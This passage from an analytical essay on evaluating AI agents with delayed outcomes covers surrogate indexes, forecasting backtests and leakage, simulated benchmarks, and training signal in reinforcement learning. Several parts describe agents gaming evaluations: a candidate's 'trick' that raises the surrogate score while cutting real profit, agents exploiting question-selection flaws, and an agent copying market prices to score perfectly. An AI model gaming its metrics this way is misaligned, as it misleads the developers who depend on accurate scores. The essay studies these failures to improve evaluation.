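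In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition that rules out such cases. Once the evaluator knows the surrogate, knowing which agent a customer dealt with must give no further information about the outcome. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, uses a version for averages:

**average outcome, given the surrogate and the agent = average outcome, given the surrogate alone**

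If the new agent satisfies 70% of impatient customers instead of 40%, the share of satisfied customers who stay falls from 77% to 71%, because more of them are impatient. Knowing which agent served a satisfied customer still helps predict whether that customer stays, so the condition fails. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) splits the condition into two requirements. The agent's whole effect on the outcome must pass through the surrogate, and no unrecorded factor, such as patience in this example, may influence both the surrogate and the outcome.

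### The surrogate index

A single early measure seldom carries the whole effect of a change. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang therefore combined several measures into one prediction. The evaluator starts with historical records that contain both the early measures and the long-run outcome, and fits a model that predicts the outcome from the measures. Next, the evaluator assigns new customers to the two agents at random and records only their early measures. The model converts these into a predicted outcome for each customer, called the surrogate index. The estimated long-run effect is a difference between two averages:

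**estimated effect = average index with the new agent − average index with the old agent**

Besides random assignment, the method needs two assumptions, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) states formally. The first, surrogacy, is Prentice's condition applied to all the early measures together. The second, comparability, means that customers with the same early measures have the same average long-run outcomes in the new experiment as in the historical records. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) uses the index to study price discounts, so surrogacy requires the discounts to affect later retention and revenue only through measures such as early revenue and how much content customers consume.

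Adding more measures makes it more plausible that they carry the whole effect. It doesn't remove an unrecorded influence such as patience.

### Satisfied customers who leave

Now suppose satisfaction does help keep customers. With the old agent, 80% of satisfied customers stay for a year, compared with 50% of the others. The new agent satisfies more people, partly by promising refunds that the company later refuses.

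| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied after one week | 60% | 75% |
| Satisfied customers who stay a year | 80% | 68% |
| Other customers who stay a year | 50% | 50% |
| Retention predicted by the index | 68% | 72.5% |
| Actual retention | 68% | 63.5% |

The index predicts that retention will rise by 4.5 percentage points, but it falls by 4.5 points. The surrogacy assumption fails because satisfied customers are less likely to stay if they dealt with the new agent. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a surrogate gets the direction of the long-run effect wrong.

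Comparability would fail if, for example, a rival service opened after the historical period and only 70% of satisfied customers now stayed, whichever agent they dealt with. Satisfying 15% more customers would then raise retention by 3 points instead of the predicted 4.5, so the index would overstate the gain but still predict its direction correctly.

The paradox can also occur when the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) describes a change to a streaming service that greatly increases viewing among people unlikely to cancel and slightly reduces it among people close to cancelling. Total viewing and cancellations both rise.

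A wrong index can still give a precise estimate. In the support example, with 2,000 customers per agent and a well-estimated historical relation, the predicted gain has a standard error of 0.44 points, so the false gain is about ten standard errors above zero. The actual fall in retention, measured a year later, would be only three standard errors below zero. The index varies less than retention does because it leaves out the variation that satisfaction doesn't explain. A surrogate that explains little of the outcome can therefore produce a narrower interval than one that explains a lot.

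### Two hundred experiments at Netflix

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, tested the method on 200 Netflix experiments with personalization algorithms, in which 1,098 groups of users received a changed algorithm. The long-run outcome was a daily measure averaged over 63 days. The surrogate, which they call an "auto-surrogate", was the same measure on each of the first 14 days. A linear model predicted the 63-day average from the 14 daily values.

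The index and the full 63 days of data led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Agreement was weaker for launch decisions, where a change goes live if its effect is positive and significant. Of the changes that met this rule on the index, 79% also met it on the full data (the precision). The index identified 65% of the changes that met the rule on the full data (the recall). No change that met the rule on the index had a significantly negative measured effect over the 63 days.

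High agreement is easy to reach when most changes have no detectable effect. About 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, so a rule that called every change non-significant would have agreed with the full data about 79% of the time and launched nothing. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes deserve a launch by the 63-day test. With the reported precision and recall, the index would correctly recommend 65 of them, miss 35 and wrongly recommend 17 others. It would disagree with the 63-day test on 52 of the 1,000 changes, so agreement would be about 95% even though the index missed 35% of the changes that deserved a launch.

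The published figures are slightly inconsistent. About 21% of the 63-day results and 13.5% of the index results were significant, so at least 7.5% of the conclusions must differ, and agreement can't exceed 92.5%. Precision and recall are also measured against a noisy standard, since some of the 63-day conclusions were wrong.

The test was also fairly easy because the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average and both results come from the same users. A group that did better by chance early on would therefore tend to do better on both measures. The study also doesn't cover what happens after two months, when an effect on subscriptions could still change.

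### What practitioners trust

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most experiments on these platforms last three days to three months, but the companies care about results over a quarter or a year. The participants largely agreed that effects seldom change sign in the long run, although they often change in size. At Pinterest, for example, a notification badge raised daily use by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run.

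Reversals were more common for changes to pricing, aggressive ways of making money in games, and changes to the quality of content. Facebook removed some of its quality rules for a random group of users. After one month they were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's after three months.

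The participants found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the early value of the outcome itself. They distrusted complicated indexes because nobody could explain to a decision-maker why the index had changed. But they mostly judged surrogates by whether short and long experiments led to the same decision, and the Netflix figures show that this test can be easy to pass. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence on reversals is scarce. Companies also tend to stop ordinary experiments early when the effects are very large, so the long experiments aren't a random sample.

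Participants preferred surrogates learned from past experiments to those learned from ordinary records. In an experiment, random assignment changes the early measure, so a trait such as patience can't explain why early and late effects move together across experiments. But noise can, because a group that happens to contain keener users will have high results both early and late. Even placebo experiments, in which the groups receive identical treatment, show a strong relation between early and late "effects". One remedy is to randomly split each experiment's users in half, then measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other.

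*Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) examined 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. If surrogacy and comparability both held and the relations were linear, the treatment effects should follow the same trend over time as the ordinary outcomes. A test rejected this shared trend (p = 0.00002). Hartog and colleagues instead predict the effect on day 55 directly from the effects on days 6 to 19, using the past experiments with the most similar early effects. This produced smaller errors than predicting each group's outcome separately. They had only group averages, so they couldn't compare their method with the original index, which uses individual records. Their method still assumes that a new experiment resembles the old ones.

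### Violations too small to detect

Chen compared seven estimation methods on simulated experiments with eleven designs. In the main comparison, each experiment has 10,000 customers, with long-run outcomes known for only 20% of them. When surrogacy held, the surrogate index reduced the error by a factor of 2.9 compared with using the known outcomes alone, equivalent to having 8.5 times as many known outcomes. PPI++, the weighted correction with completed outcomes described in the previous section, reduced the error by a factor of 1.4, equivalent to having about twice as many.

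In a version that accounted for timing, customers enrolled over four weeks and each outcome took two weeks to arrive. After two and a half weeks, the surrogate index gave a slightly narrower interval than the complete data would give at week six. PPI++ saved only about half a week.

The ranking changed when part of the effect bypassed the surrogate. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true effect and how often a test comparing the two estimates indicated a problem.

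| Share of the effect that bypasses the surrogate | Surrogate index intervals correct | PPI++ intervals correct | Test gives a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 95% | 6% |
| 20% | 68% | 96% | 13% |
| 40% | 2% | 96% | 63% |

With 10,000 customers, a bypass of about 9% to 37% of the effect made the index's intervals seriously unreliable, but the test usually missed it. With 100,000, the range was about 3% to 16%. More data makes the test more sensitive, but it also narrows the index's interval, so a smaller bias is enough to make the interval miss the true effect. Chen found this range in only one design, so it may differ for other kinds of violation.

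The problem also appeared when Chen hid most of the purchases in data from a real marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. An index based on early signals was off by 25%, and its intervals were correct only 7% of the time. The test gave a warning in 11% of the random splits.

An index learned from old data failed in a similar way. When the link between surrogate and outcome became 40% stronger after the historical period, only 31% of its intervals contained the true value. PPI++ intervals can contain the true value as little as 57% of the time if the known outcomes come from the customers who enrolled first and the effect grows during enrolment.

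Chen recommends PPI++ for the main analysis and the surrogate index as a secondary check when the known outcomes are a large enough random sample.

### Many fast tests or a few slow ones

A surrogate that estimates the long-run effect poorly can still lead to good decisions. Many fast tests can produce more improvement than a few slow ones if four conditions hold: developers have more ideas than they can evaluate with slow tests, faster tests let them try more of these ideas, the surrogate identifies better ideas often enough, and its errors for new ideas resemble its errors for old ones.

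Zhang and colleagues make this argument for Netflix. With a recall of 65%, the company would need about 53% more experiments to find as many winners, and replacing two-month tests with two-week tests could quadruple its testing capacity. They assume that extra experiments cost little, that the additional ideas are as good as the current ones, and that the gains from separate launches add up. These assumptions are more doubtful for AI agents, because a new version may take months to build and a run can be expensive. Slow tests can also run in parallel, so waiting a year limits how many ideas a developer can test only if test capacity is scarce or later ideas depend on earlier results.

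How well the surrogate must rank the candidates follows from the figures for the winner's curse given earlier. If scores and true profits are normally distributed, then:

**expected gain from choosing the top scorer = correlation × expected highest score × spread of true profits**

The correlation is between the candidates' scores and their true profits, and the highest score is measured in standard deviations. If true profits have a standard deviation of $500, choosing the best of five agents with a slow test whose correlation is 0.9 gains about $520 on average. Choosing the best of 100 with a surrogate whose correlation is 0.6 gains about $750, and the surrogate still gains more than the slow test as long as its correlation is above about 0.42.

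A stable bias in a surrogate doesn't affect the choice between agents. The ranking stays the same if the surrogate overstates every agent's profit by $1,000 or halves every difference between agents.

Chen's simulations support the argument under favourable conditions. In a series of 200 small experiments, decisions based only on the known long-run outcomes lost 84% of the possible gain. PPI++ lost 74% and the surrogate index 40%. When the surrogate had the wrong sign in 10% of the experiments, the index lost 55%, still less than PPI++, but harmful launches rose from 0.2 to 3.2 per series. A surrogate can therefore perform better on average and still make mistakes that a developer would badly want to avoid.

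### Agents that move only the surrogate

The premise that the historical relation between a surrogate and the outcome also holds for new ideas is the hardest to defend for AI agents. A developer who selects or trains agents on a surrogate favours any behaviour that raises it, including behaviour that does not improve the outcome. The historical relation was estimated from agents without that behaviour, so it may not hold for new agents that have it.

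Suppose one candidate in 20 has found a trick that raises its score by three standard deviations and lowers its true profit by $500. The top scorer among 100 candidates will almost always be one that uses the trick. Instead of gaining $750, the developer gets an agent that earns about $130 less than an average candidate without the trick. A batch of five contains such an agent only 23% of the time, while a batch of 100 nearly always does. Fast testing is attractive because it lets developers compare more candidates, but this also makes them more likely to select one that exploits a weakness in the surrogate.

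Companies see the same problem without AI agents. A participant in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe gave the example of user activity on day 7, which predicts activity on day 60. A team could raise day-7 activity by sending users a notification every seven days, but it would then no longer predict day-60 activity in the same way.

Unlike most medical treatments, agents also keep acting after the evaluator has measured the surrogate. If two simulated shops have the same cash, stock and customers at the end of March, but different agents run them until December, their profits will probably differ. Knowing which agent runs a shop then helps predict its profit beyond what any March measurement can, so Prentice's condition fails. Permanent changes to a website have the same problem. The support example avoids it only if each customer deals with the agent once.

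### Evidence for AI agents

The field results from Netflix, DoorDash and the other companies all come from product experiments on people, most of which tested changes to an established product on very large numbers of users. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that chatbots may pose a similar problem but report no results for them. There is much less evidence on whether early measures predict the long-run results of different AI agents.

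*The Stochastic Gap* (2026) compares a prediction with later results for one simulated agent that handles business cases. At one setting, the prediction based on the first 80% of cases was that the agent would get 67.5% of its unsupervised steps right, and it got 63.7% right on the remaining cases. An error of about four points is fairly small, but a test with one agent can't show whether the same kind of prediction would rank two agents correctly.

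*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) measures how agents work during long AI research tasks, including how well they recover from setbacks. It treats these measures as proxies and warns that an agent with few setbacks can score high without showing that it can recover from repeated ones. An agent given easier work would also look more resilient because it would face fewer setbacks.

A direct way to test a surrogate would be to treat each past release of an agent as one experiment and check whether the releases that improved the surrogate also improved the long-run outcome. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) discusses this approach, called trial-level surrogacy, for systems built on language models. The number of releases limits the precision, no matter how many customers each one served. If a developer has ten past releases and finds a correlation of 0.8 between the two improvements, the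 95% interval for the true correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.95. In the example above, a correlation of 0.3 would be too weak to justify replacing the slow test, while 0.95 would make the surrogate better than the slow test.

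## Replayed and simulated events as a way to avoid waiting

Evaluators of forecasting agents, which estimate the probability of events, can sometimes get the true outcome without waiting, so they don't need a surrogate for it. In a backtest, they ask about an event that has already happened and let the agent see only what people knew beforehand. They can also ask about a simulated world and run the simulation to find out what happens.

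### Forecasting from 1 July

In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) asked agents 287 yes-or-no questions as of 1 July 2026. One was whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter would exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The quarter was over, but the estimate did not come out until 13 August, so an agent placed at 1 July had to forecast it. Language-model agents wrote 254 of the questions, and the other 33 came from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events.

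The agents could search an archive of about 20 million news pages that a web crawler had saved before 1 July, along with old versions of 684 Wikipedia articles. They could also search the live web through a filter. A language model that was given neither the question nor the answer checked each page and withheld it if it contained later information or if its date was unclear. It withheld 16% of about 303,000 pages. A more thorough review of 3,087 pages found 14 that seemed to reveal later events but had passed the filter.

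The scores below again use the Brier Index, on which a constant forecast of 50% scores 50 out of 100.

| Model | No search | Archive only | Archive and filtered web |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 57.6 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 57.2 | 58.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 57.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 50.3 | 50.5 | 51.8 |

Searching both sources helped all eight models tested, by 3.4 points on average. Searching the archive alone gave about four fifths of that gain, so pages the web filter missed can't explain most of it. The agents were still far from perfect. Since 62% of the answers were yes, a forecaster who always said 62% would have scored 51.5.

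Searching can improve forecasts, but it doesn't help when the published consensus is wrong. Without search, the models gave a 60% to 83% chance that the Bank of Korea would leave its interest rate unchanged in July. After finding reports of a split vote and rising inflation, all of them lowered this to 30% or less, and the bank raised the rate. But every model gave at least a 72% chance that Disney's new *Moana* film would earn more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend, as industry forecasts suggested, and it earned $43.1 million.

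### What the model learned in training

A backtest measures forecasting only if the agent can't find out the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answer can leak, some of which also affect the trading tests discussed earlier.

The first way later information can leak into a replayed test is through the model's training data. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff date as advice to users, but they don't guarantee that all the training data is older. A version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and denied knowing about later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. This doesn't prove a leak, because newspapers were already discussing a possible November meeting in October and the model could have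 guessed the date.

Even a vague memory of an outcome can improve a model's score considerably. Suppose that without the memory, a model would forecast 60% for an event that then happened, for a Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better). If something it read in training moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 80%, the score falls to 0.04. Moving the forecast halfway therefore gives three quarters of the improvement that knowing the answer would give, a rule that Zhang and Stadie (2026) derive in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*.

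The usual check for such leaks compares a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this check can't identify leaks by itself, because a model's training data also contains more legitimate information about periods close to the cutoff. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four of the five did better on the older questions, by up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to the crowd's forecasts, although their training data couldn't have included the answers.

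The July test has the same ambiguity. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score without search and the latest stated cutoff, June 2026. Its score may reflect greater skill, more recent background knowledge or memorized outcomes. Wang and colleagues argue that the low scores without search show that no model knew the outcomes. Those scores rule out widespread memorization, but not partial knowledge of a few events.

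A second model whose training ended before any of the events can help separate leakage from the effect of ageing knowledge. Suppose the tested agent has an average Brier score of 0.15 on events before its training cutoff and 0.22 on events after it, while the second model scores 0.20 and 0.23 on the same two sets. If ageing knowledge affects both models equally, it accounts for 0.03 of the agent's 0.07 rise, and leakage accounts for the other 0.04. The agent's corrected score on the earlier events is then 0.19. But a second model too weak to benefit from recent knowledge would make the leakage look larger than it is.

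### What the search engine returns

An agent can also find the answer in its search results. Search engines can restrict results by date, but a page often keeps its original date after an update, and an old article may appear next to today's headlines. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 questions. For 71% of them, at least one page contained important later information, and for 41%, a page directly revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse, at 81% and 55%. The forecaster's Brier score was 0.24 with leak-free pages, barely better than always predicting 50%, and 0.10 with pages that strongly hinted at the answer or revealed it.

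Removing every page with later information still doesn't keep that information from influencing search results, because the search engine ranks old pages using current data. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only results from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only after the pandemic began. The July archive avoids this problem by ranking pages using only word statistics from before the forecast date.

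### Questions that give away the answer

A question's presence in a backtest can reveal its answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and an evaluator used the question in a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if the answer was no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early in this way. In another, at least 10% were trivial to answer for anyone who knew when they had resolved.

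Questions written from later news reports have a similar flaw. One dataset asks whether a body would turn up in a bin on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. After training on other questions from that dataset, a small language model from 2021 picked the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time without reading any news, compared with 25% for guessing.

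The July test still has some of this problem. All its questions had resolved by 17 September, but their deadlines extend to the end of December. A question about whether something will happen by December can resolve in September only if the event happens early or becomes impossible, so selecting resolved questions probably favours those with the answer yes. The software that ran the GPT models also gave them the date of the run, which could have helped them detect this. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the writers could see the outcomes of some questions. These flaws matter less for comparing agents than for judging how good they are, unless some agents exploit them more than others.

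### Few clean events, all from one summer

A replayed event must have resolved after the model's training data ends, so that the outcome can't have leaked into training, and before the evaluation, so that the evaluator doesn't have to wait. Claude Opus 5.5 has a training cutoff in June 2026 and came out in September, so on its release day the evaluator had at most about three months of suitable events. For GPT-6 Astra, which has an April cutoff, the period was four or five months. An evaluator who doesn't trust stated cutoffs can count only events that resolve after the model's release, but then none are available on release day.

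Backtesting can't remove the wait for long-range forecasts, because a clean test of year-ahead forecasts is possible only a year after the model's training cutoff. By then, the developer may already have replaced the model. Paleka and colleagues add that the period usable for backtesting is shrinking, because cutoffs are moving closer to release dates and new models arrive more often.

Wang and colleagues can generate more questions automatically, but all of them will share the same few months of history, which limits the effective sample size, as in the earlier market example. Agents can also gain from gambling on that shared history. Suppose an election is a toss-up, and many questions each have a two-thirds chance of a yes if one party wins and a one-third chance if the other does. An agent that forecasts 50% on every question has an average Brier score of 0.25 either way. A second agent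 assumes the first party will win and forecasts 67%, scoring 0.22 if it is right and 0.33 if it is wrong. Its expected score is worse, at 0.28, but it beats the first agent half the time. If a third agent bets on the other party, one of the two that gambled will almost certainly come first, and adding questions about the same election makes this more certain.

The remedy is to test agents on several dates, far enough apart that different events matter. In an earlier set of 232 questions by Wang and colleagues, as of 1 March, searching the archive lowered the scores of two of the three models tested, whereas in July it raised the scores of all eight. The agents had a smaller search budget in March, so the difference may not be due to the date. Comparing a model tested in March with one tested in July would also require the difficulty adjustment described earlier.

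### A future that can run again

Simulated worlds don't have this shortage. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations build cities, trade and fight. The forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60 and predicts its state at seven later points, up to turn 270. For example, it might predict whether a civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The benchmark has 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 numerical ones, drawn from only 11 separate games. The evaluator can generate more games at any time, and no model has read about them in training.

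The average Brier scores of nine selected models ranged from 0.220 to 0.313, so some did worse than always forecasting 50%. The models answered questions about turn 60 almost perfectly, which shows they could read the reports. Their average score worsened from 0.205 for forecasts 30 turns ahead to 0.287 for forecasts 150 turns ahead.

Unlike real events, a game can also be rerun with one change. The evaluator can copy it, give one civilization an extra 500 gold, and check whether a model correctly predicts what changes.

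Lee and colleagues also suggest running the same game many times with different seeds and scoring each forecast against how often the event happens. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and two agents forecast 70% and 60%. The expected difference in their Brier scores is 0.01, and detecting it with 80% power takes about 660 such questions with one outcome each. With 100 reruns per question, about seven questions are enough. The number of simulated futures is roughly the same in both cases, so the method reduces only the number of forecasts needed. Rerunning games also can't show how the agents compare on other kinds of question.

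### Whether rankings carry over to real events

A simulated test is useful for choosing a real forecaster only if agents that do well in the game also do well outside it. Lee and colleagues compared 30 models' scores on the game with their scores on real questions from ForecastBench. They also compared the game scores with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability that combines many benchmarks.

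| Turns ahead | Rank correlation with real forecasting | Rank correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 90 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 120 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 150 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 180 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| 210 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| All | 0.43 | 0.48 |

If scores are roughly normal, a rank correlation of 0.43 means the game and the real questions rank two randomly chosen models in the same order about 65% of the time. With 30 models, the 95% interval for this correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.7.

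General ability may explain most of the agreement between game scores and real forecasting scores. Its rank correlation with real forecasting scores is 0.68 among the 23 models with both scores. Adjusting for general ability lowers the correlation between game and real scores to about 0.16 overall and 0.35 at 30 turns, and neither is clearly above zero. These adjusted figures are approximate because the correlations come from slightly different sets of models. An evaluator who already has a general ability score may therefore learn little more about real forecasting from the game.

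*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports stronger agreement in a larger Freeciv benchmark with 475 games. Its overall score combines forecasting with inferring hidden facts about the game and predicting the effects of changes to it. This score correlated with several real forecasting leaderboards at between 0.79 and 0.95, but each comparison covered only four to six models. Even with six models, a correlation of 0.79 has a 95% interval from about −0.06 to 0.98. Pooling the comparisons gave a statistically significant correlation of 0.73.

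The pooled correlation between Li and colleagues' score and general ability was 0.76, which doesn't support their conclusion that the score tracks forecasting ability more closely than general ability.

Both studies compare different models, many of them far apart in ability. A developer would need to know whether a revision that improves an agent's score in the game also improves its real forecasts, but neither study tests this. The computer players in *ForecastBench-Sim* follow fixed rules, unlike people and governments, which adapt.

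### Scoring a forecast before the event

A third way is to ask about real events that are still undecided and score the forecasts immediately. No answer can leak because none exists yet, but the evaluator has to compare the forecasts with something other than the outcome.

An agent's forecast can be scored before the event resolves by comparing it with the current price in a prediction market, which reflects the bettors' combined estimate of the probability. ForecastBench uses crowd forecasts in this way for unresolved market questions. If the price is accurate, this removes the noise from chance outcomes. Suppose the price and the true probability are both 60%, and two agents forecast 55% and 40%. Their squared distances from the price are 0.0025 and 0.04, so the first agent is closer. Detecting the same gap from outcomes would take about 120 such questions.

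If the market price is wrong, the method can give the less accurate agent a better score. If the price were 45%, the second agent would look better even though the true probability is still 60%. An agent that finds the price online and copies it gets a perfect score. The method can therefore identify agents whose forecasts are far from a good consensus, but it cannot show that an agent is better than the market.

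Showing that an agent can beat the market requires outcomes. For 54 of the July questions, Wang and colleagues recorded the Polymarket price just before the forecast date and blocked the agents from prediction-market sites. After the questions resolved, six of the eight models scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it. On 233 questions, the 95% interval for the difference between two search settings of a single leading model was about ±1 to ±1.7 points. The interval would be about twice as wide on 54 questions. It would be wider still for a comparison with the market if, as is probable, an agent's forecasts differ more from the market's than from its own under another search setting. A lead of 2.7 points is therefore weak evidence that an agent beat the market.

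An agent that forecasts less accurately than a prediction market can still improve on the market's forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets. The agent did slightly worse than the market, but combining its forecasts with the market prices did better than the prices alone. This can happen when the agent and the market make different errors. If the true probability is 70%, the market says 60% and the agent says 90%, their average of 75% is closer than either. Scoring the agent by its distance from the market price would count disagreement that improves the combined forecast as error.

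The other option is to check whether an agent's forecasts are consistent. If it gives a 60% chance that a law will pass and a 60% chance that it won't, at least one forecast is wrong. Someone could sell the agent a 60-cent bet on each outcome, pay out one dollar whatever happens, and keep 20 cents. The probability that two events both happen should also equal the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first.

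*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) found that forecasters' average consistency scores correlate strongly with their Brier scores. Checks based on Bayes' rule, which governs how probabilities should change with evidence, predicted Brier scores best. Consistency checks don't need a market, so they also work for obscure questions and events decades away.

A failed consistency check proves that some of an agent's probabilities are wrong, but an agent can pass every check and still forecast badly. The agent that assumed one party would win the election could do so, because all its forecasts follow from the same unjustified assumption. Training an agent to be consistent could also weaken the correlation between consistency and accuracy, as with any surrogate.

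## Feedback delay and the amount of training signal

Developers use outcomes to improve agents as well as to judge them. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task and gets a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. A single reward at the end doesn't show which decisions led to it. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method, compares several runs of the same task. If two of eight runs succeed, it makes every decision in those two more likely and every decision in the other six less likely, even though some failed runs contain useful decisions and some successful ones contain pointless ones.

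### At most one bit per run

One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. For a run that succeeds with probability p, the average information in the result is:

**bits per run = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)**

A pass/fail result gives an average of 1 bit of information at a 50% success rate, 0.47 at 10%, 0.08 at 1% and 0.01 at 0.1%. A 99% success rate also gives only 0.08 bits, because the result is nearly always the expected one. GRPO has a further problem at low success rates because it learns from differences between runs in a group. At a 1% success rate, all runs in a group of eight fail 92% of the time, and GRPO then gets no training signal from the group.

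Language models get most of their knowledge from pre-training, in which they learn to predict the next token of a text. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that each token provides about 3 bits for most of that stage. In reinforcement learning, an answer with a long chain of reasoning takes more than 10,000 tokens and a long agent task takes perhaps a million, but each provides at most one bit if the reward is only success or failure. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per unit of compute than pre-training. This range is rough, because dividing Ord's estimates gives a factor of 30,000 for the reasoning tasks and 3 million for the agent tasks, and the million-token figure is a guess.

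If a model would produce a correct answer 1% of the time, showing it that answer provides log₂(100) = 6.6 bits, about 80 times the information it gets from an average attempt of its own. A model therefore needs a reasonable success rate before reinforcement learning can teach it much. An essay, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), credits this point to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It adds that developers now first use "mid-training" on examples of similar tasks to raise the success rate.

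*LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment that fits the argument. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which provides at most 320,000 bits of information. Training only an add-on with 3 million parameters worked as well as training the whole model. This doesn't prove that information was the limit, since a small add-on would also be enough if better maths required only a small change to the model.

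### Few bits, large gains

The number of bits in a model's rewards limits how much it can learn from them, but not how useful that knowledge is. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* points out that reinforcement learning often improves a model within ten updates and can take it from barely doing a task to nearly perfect within hundreds or thousands. The essay suggests this happens because every bit of reward concerns the task, while most tokens in a text have little to do with it. In support, it claims that training a model to imitate its own successful runs works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation gives feedback on every token. The essay is openly speculative and gives no measurements for this comparison.

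Ord also accepts that bits differ in value, and expects the shortage of bits to make skills narrower. A model would become very good at the tasks it trained on but improve less at others. The two accounts therefore agree that a few bits can greatly improve an agent at something it already sometimes does, but an agent that has never kept a shop solvent for a year may need to learn much more.

More detailed rewards could provide more information per run. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. A noisy outcome can carry far less. Suppose true mean profit varies across versions of the shopkeeper with a standard deviation of $500, and luck adds a standard deviation of $2,000 to each run. If both are normally distributed, a year's profit provides only ½ × log₂(1 + 500² / 2,000²) ≈ 0.04 bits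 about how good a version is, because most of the variation in profit comes from luck.

Feedback on each step helps more than feedback only at the end of a run. In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a student model attempts problems and a better teacher model grades every token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. The researchers first trained a model on maths with reinforcement learning, which took 70 updates, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy reached the teacher's level in under 10 updates and with 50 to 100 times less compute. The teacher can grade tokens before a run finishes, so this method also shortens the feedback delay.

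The saving is large but much smaller than the increase in feedback, from one result per run to as many as thousands of graded tokens. Most of the grades must therefore have added little. The method also needs a teacher that can already do the task, and here the teacher had learned it from final rewards. No such teacher exists for a year-long business that no model runs well.

### Parallel runs and successive updates

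More runs provide more bits, but they don't make the results arrive sooner. Suppose a developer trains the shopkeeper in real shops for a year at a time. With 1,000 shops instead of one, the random error in the update shrinks by a factor of about 32, but the developer still makes only one update that year. If each update has to use results from the latest version of the agent, then:

**successive updates per year = one year / latency**

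Ord cites the technology writer Steve Newman, who points out that a model trained on month-long projects would learn very slowly if each project provided only one bit. Running a thousand projects in parallel would provide up to 1,000 bits a month, but the developer would still be limited to 12 successive updates a year.

The table shows how long two real training runs would have taken if their outcomes had been slower to arrive. The maths training at Thinking Machines took 70 updates, and the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, took 10,400.

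| Latency | 70 updates | 10,400 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3 days | 14 months |
| 1 day | 10 weeks | 28 years |
| 1 month | 6 years | 870 years |
| 1 year | 70 years | 10,400 years |

Staggering the runs only partly solves this problem. If new shops open every week, the developer gets results every week and can make 52 updates a year, but each update uses results from an agent that is 52 updates out of date. According to the 2026 essay, older game-playing agents learned well from such stale data, but language models are very sensitive to it. Even tiny numerical differences between the software that runs the model and the software that trains it can make training collapse. Importance weights can in theory correct for the difference between the old and new agents, but they become extreme over long runs, as they do when estimating rare events.

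### Four slow rounds or 365 fast ones

A faster but less accurate measure allows more updates. The following model only illustrates that trade-off. In each round, a developer makes 20 variants of the current agent, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score.

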